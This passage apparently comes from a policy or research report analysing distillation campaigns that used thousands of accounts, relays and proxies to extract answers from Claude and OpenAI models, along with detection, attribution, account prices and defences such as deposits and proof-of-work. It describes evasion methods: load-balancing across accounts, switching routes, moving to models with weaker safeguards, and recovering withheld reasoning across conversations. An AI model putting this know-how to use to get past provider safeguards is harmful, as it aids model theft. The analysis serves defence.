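Alibaba must therefore have had other reasons to use thousands of accounts. One may have been the limits on the amount of text, since long programming tasks use a lot of it, and another may have been the spending caps. An account that sends 860 requests a day sends about 26,000 a month, and it would reach the lowest tier's $500 cap if the average request cost more than about two cents. The company also needed a way around Anthropic's ban on customers in China, and the services that provide such access use large numbers of accounts. Spreading the work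 across accounts also limits how much is lost with each ban.

An account that costs c and sends q requests adds c/q to the attacker's price per request. Each extra dollar per account would therefore have added about 25 cents per request in OpenAI's case, 1.8 cents for Moonshot's relay, 0.15 cents for the February campaigns and 0.04 cents for Zhipu. The campaigns that caps affect least, because they send few requests per account, are the most sensitive to the price of an account.

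These surcharges are probably too high, because the campaigns shared accounts with other users. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, it had described a proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If ten customers share an account, each has to cover only a tenth of its cost, even though each sends few requests through it.

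### How the providers linked the accounts

Providers have grouped accounts by shared prompts, payment details, network data and timing. The prompt was often the clearest sign that accounts were linked. Alibaba's software made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding the same instruction to every request. In February, Anthropic published an approximation of another prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A single request like this looks harmless, but variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. OpenAI also found 16,000 requests by their common extraction pattern.

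In February, Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts by their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and synchronized traffic. It concluded that DeepSeek was balancing the load across the accounts to send more requests and avoid detection. Khilar has experimented with detecting this kind of coordination from timing, without payment records.

Network addresses can link new accounts to old ones. In a case that did not involve distillation, Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to write a grant application for virus research. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Its operator had logged in through proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had also used.

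A provider needs additional evidence to name the company behind a group of accounts. Anthropic says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

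Attackers can remove many of these signs. Moonshot used several types of account in the earlier campaign, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognize as a single operation. Alibaba's first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which make payment and network records less useful. But the pool's fixed instruction still appeared in every request, and a detector that compares prompts across accounts could look for it.

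### Real customers as cover

Relays are harder to detect from the content of requests, as Khilar's analysis suggested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their own customers' requests. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received answers from Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. DeepSeek selected requests from people who used certain programming tools. The requests came from real users doing their own work, including an engineer building software for a Chinese state-owned company.

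A detector that looks for unusual questions would find little in such traffic. But the answers did not contain Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic withholds. To get it, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved an encrypted reference to the reasoning from one conversation and asked Claude in another to turn it back into text. Ordinary customers have little reason to ask for that, so these requests may be easier to detect than the relay.

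Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with Claude and OpenAI's models. If the service charged its customers, they paid for some or all of the queries and accounts, which reduces both Qp and nc in the formula for the attacker's bill, possibly to zero.

Some copiers don't need accounts with the model's provider. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors that got them from applications and routing services, which had recorded their users' exchanges. The provider sees only the original users, so a cap on SenseTime's accounts could not have prevented such a purchase.

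### Moving between routes

The September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes campaigns that spread across access routes as well as accounts. It says the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun reached American models through the American developers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators, which offer models from several developers in one place. Some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The companies also used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on where customers may be located.

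According to the advisory, their software can switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If the other routes have spare capacity, a ban interrupts the work only briefly. According to Anthropic, Alibaba did something similar with accounts, quickly moving its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

Attackers can also switch providers. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, whose safeguards made this difficult. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker. Each provider sees only its own part of such a campaign, so the agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records.

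The agencies also report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription usually has a fixed monthly price, so sharing one makes each request cheaper. Sharing puts many people on one account, the opposite of a Sybil attack, but a company can do both by sharing many subscriptions.

The agencies advise providers to look for such accounts by comparing each subscription's usage with what the customer pays. They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These checks could catch accounts like Alibaba's at its peak but would probably miss an account that sends six requests a day.

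### Bans by the thousand

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI reported that it acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in unauthorized distillation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). When it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares signs of the campaign with other model providers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the pace increased significantly over the summer.

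The cost of account closures to attackers depends on the price of replacement accounts. If OpenAI closed 10,000 accounts in a week and the attackers replaced them all at $1 each, they would spend $10,000, which would hardly matter to a company the size of Alibaba. At $100 each, they would spend $1 million.

The number of accounts OpenAI acted against does not show how well its enforcement works. The number could rise because OpenAI has become better at finding campaigns, or because attackers are using more accounts for the same work. It also doesn't measure how much each account had collected before OpenAI acted, or how many accounts belonged to honest customers.

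Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them together, because banning them one by one would give the attacker time to adapt. But the accounts can continue to collect answers during the investigation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Removing accounts is sometimes only part of the solution, as in OpenAI's July case. The activity began at a low volume on July 1, and OpenAI had stopped it by July 28, three days after the second spike. Besides banning accounts, the company closed the path that let users decrypt reasoning from one conversation in another, CyberScoop reports. This kind of fix works equally well against one account or 15,000, as long as attackers don't find another path.

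### What outsiders can check

The table includes only campaigns that providers detected, so it may misrepresent how attackers usually behave. Accounts that send a few ordinary questions and have no payment details, network or prompts in common are the least likely to appear in it. The campaigns with four and 56 requests per account show that providers can sometimes detect attackers who send very little from each account, but not how many others went unnoticed.

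Press accounts of OpenAI's case also differ on how the number of suspicious users reached 15,000. According to CyberScoop, it had climbed to 15,000 by July 28, which suggests that the campaign grew after the two spikes. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI found over 15,000 users with similar prompts after further investigation, so many of them may have been active earlier without OpenAI noticing.

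It is also unclear how much the attackers obtained. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI described the 16,000 requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI also did not give the number of users it linked to Moonshot. Anthropic describes one company that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

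Outsiders cannot easily check who was behind the accounts. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but is unsure whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told the publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence it used and says it has high confidence in its conclusions, but readers have to trust its interpretation of records that only Anthropic can see. Publishing more evidence would help attackers avoid the mistakes that exposed them.

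Similar prompts don't necessarily come from one campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that independent security researchers found the same weakness and tested it in early July. Their requests could have resembled those of the attackers, though a research team would not explain 4,000 users. The researchers fully tested the method and found that it worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the providers changed their systems. This confirms that the alleged technique was possible, but it doesn't show who used it.

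Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Moonshot of moving encrypted reasoning between conversations, which makes each accusation more credible. But the accusations are not fully independent, because the companies share information about such attacks. Anthropic says industry partners had observed the same actors in some of the February cases. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

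The US government supports the accusations. A White House memo from April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, alleges that campaigns use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. But government statements can contain errors. The joint advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The advisory dates R1 to early 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have used GPT-5 to train it. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may simply have given the wrong dates.

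The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot would not have needed an OpenAI account to train on that model's answers, so the list can't consist only of Sybil attacks.

The accusers also have a commercial interest, because the accused companies are their competitors. CyberScoop points out that Kimi is one of several Chinese models that offer good enough performance for free or at a low price. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China and used its February announcement to argue for them. It said that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and is therefore not evidence that the restrictions have failed. This gives Anthropic a reason to emphasize distillation, though the accusations may still be correct. AI companies have also faced complaints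 about data theft over their own training data, which The Decoder hints at when it adds "yes, you read that right" after mentioning Google's and OpenAI's complaints.

Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" then to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial does not address the later accusation that it forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

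Business Today raises the possibility that the activity OpenAI observed in July helped train Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model on July 16, eight days before the 16,000 requests began, so it can't have been trained on the answers to them. Only the small number of requests in the first half of July, or earlier activity that OpenAI has not described, could have contributed to its training.

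## Market evidence: what an extra account costs

The providers' figures show how many requests each account sent, but the attacker's total cost also depends on c, the cost of one more account. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of c for accounts with AI companies, but researchers have tracked the prices of fake accounts on other platforms since 2012, and those prices give a rough idea of the range.

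### Fake Twitter accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought fake Twitter accounts about every two weeks from June 2012 to April 2013, with Twitter's permission. They found 27 sellers through search engines, forums and freelance sites, and received 121,027 accounts. Prices ranged from $0.01 to $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04. Individual sellers rarely changed their prices, and they filled 70% of orders within a day.

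The prices also indicate which sign-up checks cost attackers money. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for the others. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts for about $0.10 without a verified phone number and $0.45 to $1.50 with one. Thomas and colleagues could not check whether the Facebook offers were genuine, because only Twitter had agreed to let them buy accounts.

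Sellers could let accounts age at little cost. They typically registered accounts about a month before selling them, and many advertised older accounts as better. Twitter suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. A provider that raises limits based only on an account's age would therefore add little to c. Requiring a record of paid use would add more.

Twitter then used the study's results to disable an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more, 90% of which Twitter had already suspended. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and 54% were already suspended on delivery.

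Sellers' prices did not rise noticeably, but the cost of a working account did. A buyer who pays 4 cents per account and can use only one in ten pays 40 cents for each working one. Two weeks later, a working account would have cost about 9 cents. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts, which would have shifted part of this cost to them.

### Phone-verified Google accounts

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) is a similar study of phone-verified Google accounts. The researchers tracked the prices of 14 sellers, bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, and examined 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers charged between 8.5 and 50 cents per account.

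Most of that cost came from the telephone number. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents. An email address cost less than a cent, and a network address less than two cents a month. Paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, cost less than a tenth of a cent. The cheapest accounts cost less than a SIM card because sellers reused phone numbers, as in the calculation by Maleki and colleagues.

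During the study, sellers began using numbers from free internet telephone services, and the price of an account fell by 30% to 40%. In January, Google blocked the most heavily abused of these services and limited the others it knew about to one account per number. Prices then rose by about 43% to 67%, back to their earlier level.

By April, when the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, the sellers had adapted. Only 12% of the new accounts used phone numbers from the carrier that had previously supplied 80%, and some used internet telephone services that Google had not seen before. Google's restrictions had made accounts more expensive, but buyers could still get them.

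### The price of a text message today

The best recent figures come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices for text-message verifications in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. Many platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a telephone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the index.

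The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index team identified 17 vendors and collects prices automatically from four or five of the ten with the most visitors. It weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, according to the index's *Methodology*. For example, if one vendor has 9,000 verifications at $0.10 and another has 1,000 at $1.00, the average is $0.19.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that, in the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy them.

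Prices also vary by platform, averaging $1.02 worldwide for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible telephone numbers, so someone who wants to influence people in one country needs a number from that country. Before national elections, verification prices for these two services rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

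The index covers OpenAI, but neither the university's announcement nor the index's methodology gives a price for verifying an OpenAI account. It may well be cheap, because a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. According to Anton Dek, who co-led the research, vendors recover the cost of a card through popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. Attackers therefore don't have to pay for a whole SIM card per account, even if an AI provider allows only one account per number.

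### One campaign's bill

These prices give a rough estimate of what an attacker spends on accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 sent about 16 million requests through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If each account cost $0.26, the average price of a US verification, the accounts would have cost about $6,200 in total, or about $0.39 per 1,000 requests.

The calculation prices requests at OpenAI's official 2025 rate for GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives that rate as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of words by which providers bill. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would have cost 1.125 cents.

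Under these assumptions, the requests cost $180,000 and the accounts cost $6,240, or about 3% of the total. The table gives the total cost of the accounts and their share of the bill if accounts become ten or a hundred times more expensive. It also includes two campaigns with very different numbers of requests per account.

| Campaign | Requests per account | Cost of requests | Accounts at $0.26 | Accounts at $2.60 | Accounts at $26 |
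|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | about 670 | $180,000 | $6,240 (3%) | $62,400 (26%) | $624,000 (78%) |
| Zhipu, June 2026 | about 2,800 | $8,670 | $71 (1%) | $710 (8%) | $7,100 (45%) |
| Reported by OpenAI, July 2026 | about 4 | $180 | $1,040 (85%) | $10,400 (98%) | $104,000 (99.8%) |

A tenfold price increase would have raised the total bill for the February campaigns by 30%. It would have raised the bill for the July campaign almost ninefold, to about $10,600, which is still a small amount for a company.

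The calculation assumes that Claude cost about as much as GPT-5, that the attackers paid the list price, and that they needed only a verification to open an account. It also assumes that campaigns didn't share accounts, although Anthropic found that some attackers did.

The result is sensitive to answer length. Distillers often want long explanations, and if each answer had 10,000 tokens, a request would cost about 10 cents. Accounts would then make up 0.4% of the February bill if they cost $0.26 each, and 28% if they cost $26 each.

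The break-even identity cost also depends on V, the value of the attack. If the February campaigns were worth $1 million in total, they would have become unprofitable at about $34 per account, roughly 130 times the price of a US verification. If they were worth $10 million, the break-even cost would be about $409. By comparison, Google's restrictions on telephone numbers raised prices by about half. Twitter's mass suspension raised the cost of a working account about tenfold, but most of that increase was gone within two weeks.

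### What the prices leave out

The price of a verification is only part of c. An AI company may also require a payment card, and an attacker needs separate network addresses to keep the accounts from being linked. The old Google figures suggest that addresses are cheap, but the index doesn't cover payment cards.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize and block. If the buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, including failed ones, a successful verification would cost $1.24 with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second. At $1.24, the accounts' share of the February bill would rise from 3% to 14%.

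Bulk buyers may pay less. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues found advertisements for phone verifications at $0.25 each for small orders and $0.10 to $0.15 each for orders of 100,000. But a very large buyer could push prices up, as the modest price increases before elections suggest.

Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the phone-verified accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought. A buyer who needed accounts to last a month would have had to buy about three to keep one, which raises the price per lasting account from between 8.5 and 50 cents to between 27 cents and $1.56. The February campaigns need no such adjustment for accounts that Anthropic banned after use, because its count of 24,000 should already include them. The count may not include accounts that failed before sending a request.

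None of these prices includes the attacker's own labour. Setting up the 24,000 accounts at five minutes each would take 2,000 hours. At $5 an hour, that would cost $10,000, more than the verifications. Software, some of it free, can do much of this work. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 resellers of AI access they identified used open-source systems to manage accounts' keys and distribute requests.

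### When someone else pays for the queries

So far, the attacker has paid for every query. If the attacker pays only a fraction f of the charges, the bill becomes

nc + fQp,

and the break-even identity cost becomes (V − fQp)/n. For example, suppose a million queries cost one cent each, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, and the result is worth $10,000. An attacker who pays for the queries can't make a profit. If someone else pays for all of them, the attack is profitable as long as an account costs less than $10.

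Free accounts are the simplest case, because the provider pays. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products, such as chat websites and coding tools, into an API. It traced 1,588 routes from these APIs to 64 services. On 304 routes (19%), the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, so an operator could combine the accounts' free allowances. Nearly all the projects (93%) dated from 2026.

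In this case, the attacker pays only for accounts, so a tenfold increase in c makes the attack cost ten times as much. A provider can also lower the value of each account by reducing its free allowance. At the prices used above, an attacker recovers the cost of a $0.26 account after 24 free requests.

Sign-up bonuses make new accounts especially valuable. Tencent's WorkBuddy gives free users of its international edition 100 credits a month, plus 250 at first sign-in that expire after 14 days. A new account therefore gets 350 credits in its first month, compared with 100 for an old one. Friedman and Resnick recommended the opposite, which was to impose dues on newcomers.

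Hou and colleagues found that 35 of the 62 services whose terms they could read restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. The terms of the other 27 did not mention either practice.

When attackers use a stolen key, the account's owner pays. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group stole AI keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic does not say how much this cost the key's owner.

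A stolen key also comes with its owner's limits and history. A customer on Anthropic's highest standard tier can spend up to $200,000 a month, more than the estimated cost of all the requests in the February campaigns. An owner would probably notice spending on that scale but might miss an extra few hundred dollars. Higher sign-up costs don't hinder such thefts, since the victim has already opened the account, and may even make stolen keys more attractive than new accounts.

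### Buying queries from a reseller

An attacker can also buy queries from a relay without opening accounts with the provider. The relay's price has to cover both the queries and the accounts. If that price is below the official price, either the relay gets its access cheaply, for example from free or stolen accounts, or it gives customers something other than what they paid for.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility on 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than 95% of the official price. The researchers chose questions that the genuine models could usually answer but cheaper ones often got wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the answers with those from the official API.

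Seven of the ten cheap relays gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not conclusive. In the worst case, a relay's answers under the name Claude Opus 5 were 41% correct, compared with 100% for the official model.

The test cannot identify which model answered, since a relay might have changed the instructions or settings instead. It also detected substitution only 4% of the time when Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The three cheap relays that passed may therefore have replaced some answers too.

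Some relays' advertised prices were also misleading because the relays reported extra input tokens. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API, and at least one cheap relay charged for the extra tokens. At GPT-5's input price, 60,000 extra tokens would add 7.5 cents to a request that should cost about one cent.

Wu and colleagues considered only relays with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15. Relays that serve large campaigns may be quite different from these.

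Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that some resellers charge at least as much as the provider. One sold "GPT-5" at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Customers may accept such prices because they live in countries that the provider doesn't serve, so a reseller's price does not necessarily show what its accounts cost. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models through each of three resellers, a higher price relative to the official one did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy. A company that buys training data from a reseller could therefore pay for a leading model's answers but copy a much weaker model.

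## Identity checks and other ways to make accounts costly

A US text-message verification costs about $0.26. If the February 2026 campaigns were worth $1 million, it would have taken a cost of about $34 per account to make them unprofitable. To make per-account limits work again, a provider needs a requirement that costs attackers far more than a text message but costs honest customers much less than it costs attackers. This section compares the main candidates.

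| Measure | What one more account costs the attacker | What it costs an honest customer | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period or slowly growing limit | Time, which many accounts can spend at once | The same time | Patient attackers and buyers of old accounts |
| Deposit | The deposit, if the provider catches the account | Money tied up, and a loss after a mistaken ban | Accounts that the provider never catches |
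| Computing work | Usually cents | The same work, often on slower hardware | Anyone with rented computers |
| Identity document | The price of a willing person or a convincing forgery | Time and privacy, or exclusion for lack of a document | Hired people, shell companies and relays |
| Anonymous credential with a cap | Whatever the check before it costs | Little, for those who can pass that check | The same attackers, who leave less evidence |

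### Slow starts

A waiting period adds little to the cost of obtaining identities, since an attacker can age all the accounts at once. A query limit that rises as an account builds a good record works better, as long as a ban forces the attacker to start over with a new account at the lowest limit.

Suppose a new account may send 100 queries in its first month, and the limit doubles every month until it reaches 3,200 in the sixth. An account that lasts six months can send 6,300 queries, so an attack of a million queries needs 159 accounts. If the provider bans each account at the end of its third month, each can send only 700 queries and the attack needs 1,429 accounts. Each ban prevents the 5,600 queries that the account could have sent in the next three months.

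An honest company that needs 3,200 queries a month has to spread them over five months, unless the provider believes the company and raises its limit.

If limits rise with spending, an attacker can also build a good record without paying extra, because attack queries count towards it as much as honest ones do. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. This helps a little, because an attacker who builds up slowly to avoid the check gives up part of each account's early quota.

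### Deposits

A deposit is the kind of bond that Friedman and Resnick mention. Suppose each customer leaves B dollars with the provider, which returns the money after a year unless it finds that the account was part of an attack. If the provider catches a share d of the attacker's accounts, the deposit adds an average of dB per account to the identity cost. If it wrongly bans a share e of honest customers, the deposit costs them an average of eB each.

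With B = $100, d = 20% and e = 0.1%, the attacker loses $20 per account on average and honest customers lose 10 cents. A $20 sign-up fee would deter the attacker equally well, but every honest customer would have to pay it.

If the provider catches 20% of the attacker's accounts (d = 20%), a $170 deposit would be enough to cost the attacker an average of $34 per account. If it catches only 2%, the deposit has to be $1,700 for the same effect. Disguised campaigns and relays are the hardest to catch, so deposits deter them least.

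Deposits tie up an attacker's money even if the attacker is never caught. Deposits of $170 on 24,000 accounts would total $4.08 million, and 5% interest on that is $204,000 a year, or $8.50 per account. Honest customers pay the same interest per account, and a student may not have $170 to spare. Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees therefore applies to deposits too, though less strongly.

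Unlike prepaid credit, a separate deposit keeps its full value until the provider returns it. But if the attacker paid it with a stolen card, someone else bears the loss.

### Puzzles that get harder

A provider can also require computing time. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), customers must solve a puzzle before they can read the model's answers. The provider sends a random string, and the customer's computer looks for a suffix that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zero bits. The only known way to find one is to try suffixes one after another, which takes 2^k attempts on average. The provider can check the solution with a single hash.

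The value of k depends on how much the account has learned:

1. The provider trains a group of models, called teachers, on its own training data. When a query arrives, it checks how well the teachers agree on the answer. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals about the training data, and the higher the query's privacy cost.
2. It adds this cost to the account's running total.
3. It subtracts the total that an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The difference is x.
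4. It sets a puzzle that should take a time proportional to 1.0075^x, so the work doubles whenever x grows by about 93.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on several image models. The table shows results for one that reads handwritten digits.

| Pictures sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer's digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
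| Photographs from another collection | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Pictures from a generator network | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Digits, with a more efficient training method | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles slowed attackers who sent unusual pictures, but the attacker who made the best copy sent the same kind of pictures as an honest customer and waited only 14% longer. The honest customers in these tests sent only typical pictures, so a real customer with an unusual camera might have to wait as long as the attackers who sent unusual pictures.

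A new account starts with x = 0, however much the attacker has already learned through other accounts. The attacker who sent photographs reached an excess of about 2,725 after 10,000 queries. If the excess grew evenly, it would reach 93 after about 340 queries, so the attacker could spread the queries over 30 accounts and keep each account's puzzles at no more than about twice their starting difficulty. With one account, the formula would have made the last puzzles about 700 million times as hard as the first. The measured times are much shorter than this implies, so the experiments probably capped the difficulty.

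Dziedzic and colleagues argue that extra accounts do not help because each one has to solve its own puzzles, but new accounts get easy puzzles. They also suggest setting the difficulty of each query's puzzle without using the account's history, which would remove the advantage of splitting queries across accounts. They leave this for future work. The right difficulty would be harder to set this way. The photographs caused about twice as much privacy loss as the ordinary customer's digits, so difficulty proportional to that loss would make the attacker do only about twice as much work per query. Raising difficulty more steeply would deter more attackers but also make honest customers with unusual pictures do more work.

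The more basic problem is that computing time is cheap. If one processor core costs five cents an hour to rent, the attacker's 5.9 hours cost about 30 cents, compared with $100 for 10,000 queries at one cent each. To raise the identity cost by $34, a sign-up puzzle would have to keep one core busy for 680 hours, or about four weeks. An attacker could finish much sooner by renting hundreds of cores, but an honest customer with one laptop might have to wait the full four weeks.

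The method would also be hard to apply to a large language model. The experiments used 50 to 250 teachers for each small image model, and few companies could afford to train even 50 large language models as teachers.

### Prices that follow the attack

Puzzles are an example of resource burning, which means using up a resource in a way that others can check. Networks without a central authority have long used resource burning against Sybil attacks. Its main drawback, according to *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020), is that everyone has to keep using up resources even when nobody is attacking.

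A price that rises during an attack reduces this waste. Suppose the first account opened in any hour costs one unit, the second costs two, and so on, and one honest customer joins every hour. In an hour without an attack, that customer pays one unit. If an attacker opens 100 accounts first, the attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units and the honest customer pays 101. If the attacker opens 200 accounts instead, the attacker pays 20,100 units, about four times as much, and the honest customer pays 201, about twice as much.

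Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, survey more sophisticated algorithms with the same property. If honest users join at rate J and the attacker spends at rate T, the honest users together spend at a rate of about

J + √(TJ),

ignoring constant factors. This assumes that the rate at which honest users join does not change too abruptly. An earlier algorithm had cost them about J + T, so they paid roughly as much as the attacker. Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, proved that no algorithm in a large family can do better than the square root. The table shows what the formula gives for 100 honest newcomers a day.

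| Attacker spends per day | All honest newcomers pay | Each honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 101 |

These algorithms aim to keep the attacker's identities in the minority, which is enough for a network that makes decisions by majority but not enough to prevent model extraction. A provider with a million accounts could keep the attacker below 3% and still have 24,000 colluding accounts.

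A rising entry price also does little to stop a patient attacker. In the hourly example, an attacker who opens one account an hour pays only one or two units for each. The usual solution is to charge every account again from time to time, including those of honest customers. An attacker who wants to harm a provider could also open accounts just to make joining expensive for everyone else.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that resource burning is still too expensive for most systems. They contrast it with proof of stake, which measures what participants own without using it up. Because proof of stake requires a record of everyone's stake, they expect it to remain mainly a tool for cryptocurrencies. But an API provider that holds its customers' deposits has such a record, and it can threaten to take those deposits without burning any resources.

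### Identity documents

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it described as the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not say what the new checks were or publish any figures on their effect.

The campaigns Anthropic later reported for May to July were larger than the February ones, so the stricter checks did not stop large-scale distillation. They may still have worked on the routes they covered. Anthropic did not say that Alibaba's first pool consisted of student or startup accounts.

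When only some accounts require an identity check, attackers move to the ones that don't. Suppose a provider lets unverified accounts send 100 queries and verified ones 1,000, and that an attacker can get an unverified account for $0.26 and a verified one for $20. A million queries then cost $2,600 through unverified accounts or $20,000 through verified ones, so the attacker uses unverified accounts. To make the two equally expensive, the provider would have to limit each unverified account to 13 queries, which is too few for many people trying out a model.

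If every account requires an identity document, an attacker has to pay a different person to open each account and hand it over. At $20 per person, the 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns would have cost $480,000, and the $180,000 for queries would have brought the total to $660,000. That would deter an attacker who values the result at $500,000 but not one who values it at $1 million.

Nobody knows how many people would rent out their identity at that price. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant. But Gupta and colleagues note that buyers of fake product reviews can hire users with an established online presence, and people may see opening an AI company account for someone else as just as harmless.

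Attackers may also be able to pass identity checks without using real people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists selfie checks and live video calls among the methods that capable AI systems may defeat, and recommends reconsidering how much to trust selfie checks without other evidence. If software can produce a convincing face and document, each identity costs an attacker only the price of running the software.

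Unlike telephone numbers, identity documents usually show a person's nationality, so a document check would make it harder for employees of the Chinese companies that Anthropic excludes to sign up in their own names. A shell company would still pass unless the provider also found out who owned it. A relay could keep its accounts in the names of a few hundred hired foreigners, and its customers would never have to show a document.

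Identity checks take honest users' money and time, but the main harm to them is the loss of privacy. Someone who asks a model about an illness or a violent partner may not want those questions stored next to a passport. People without accepted documents cannot sign up. If 5% of a million potential customers have no suitable document or refuse to show one, the provider loses 50,000 of them.

### One credential per person

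Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, propose personhood credentials, a scheme much like the one Friedman and Resnick preferred, with one identifier per person and no names. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. It might issue one to everyone with a tax number.

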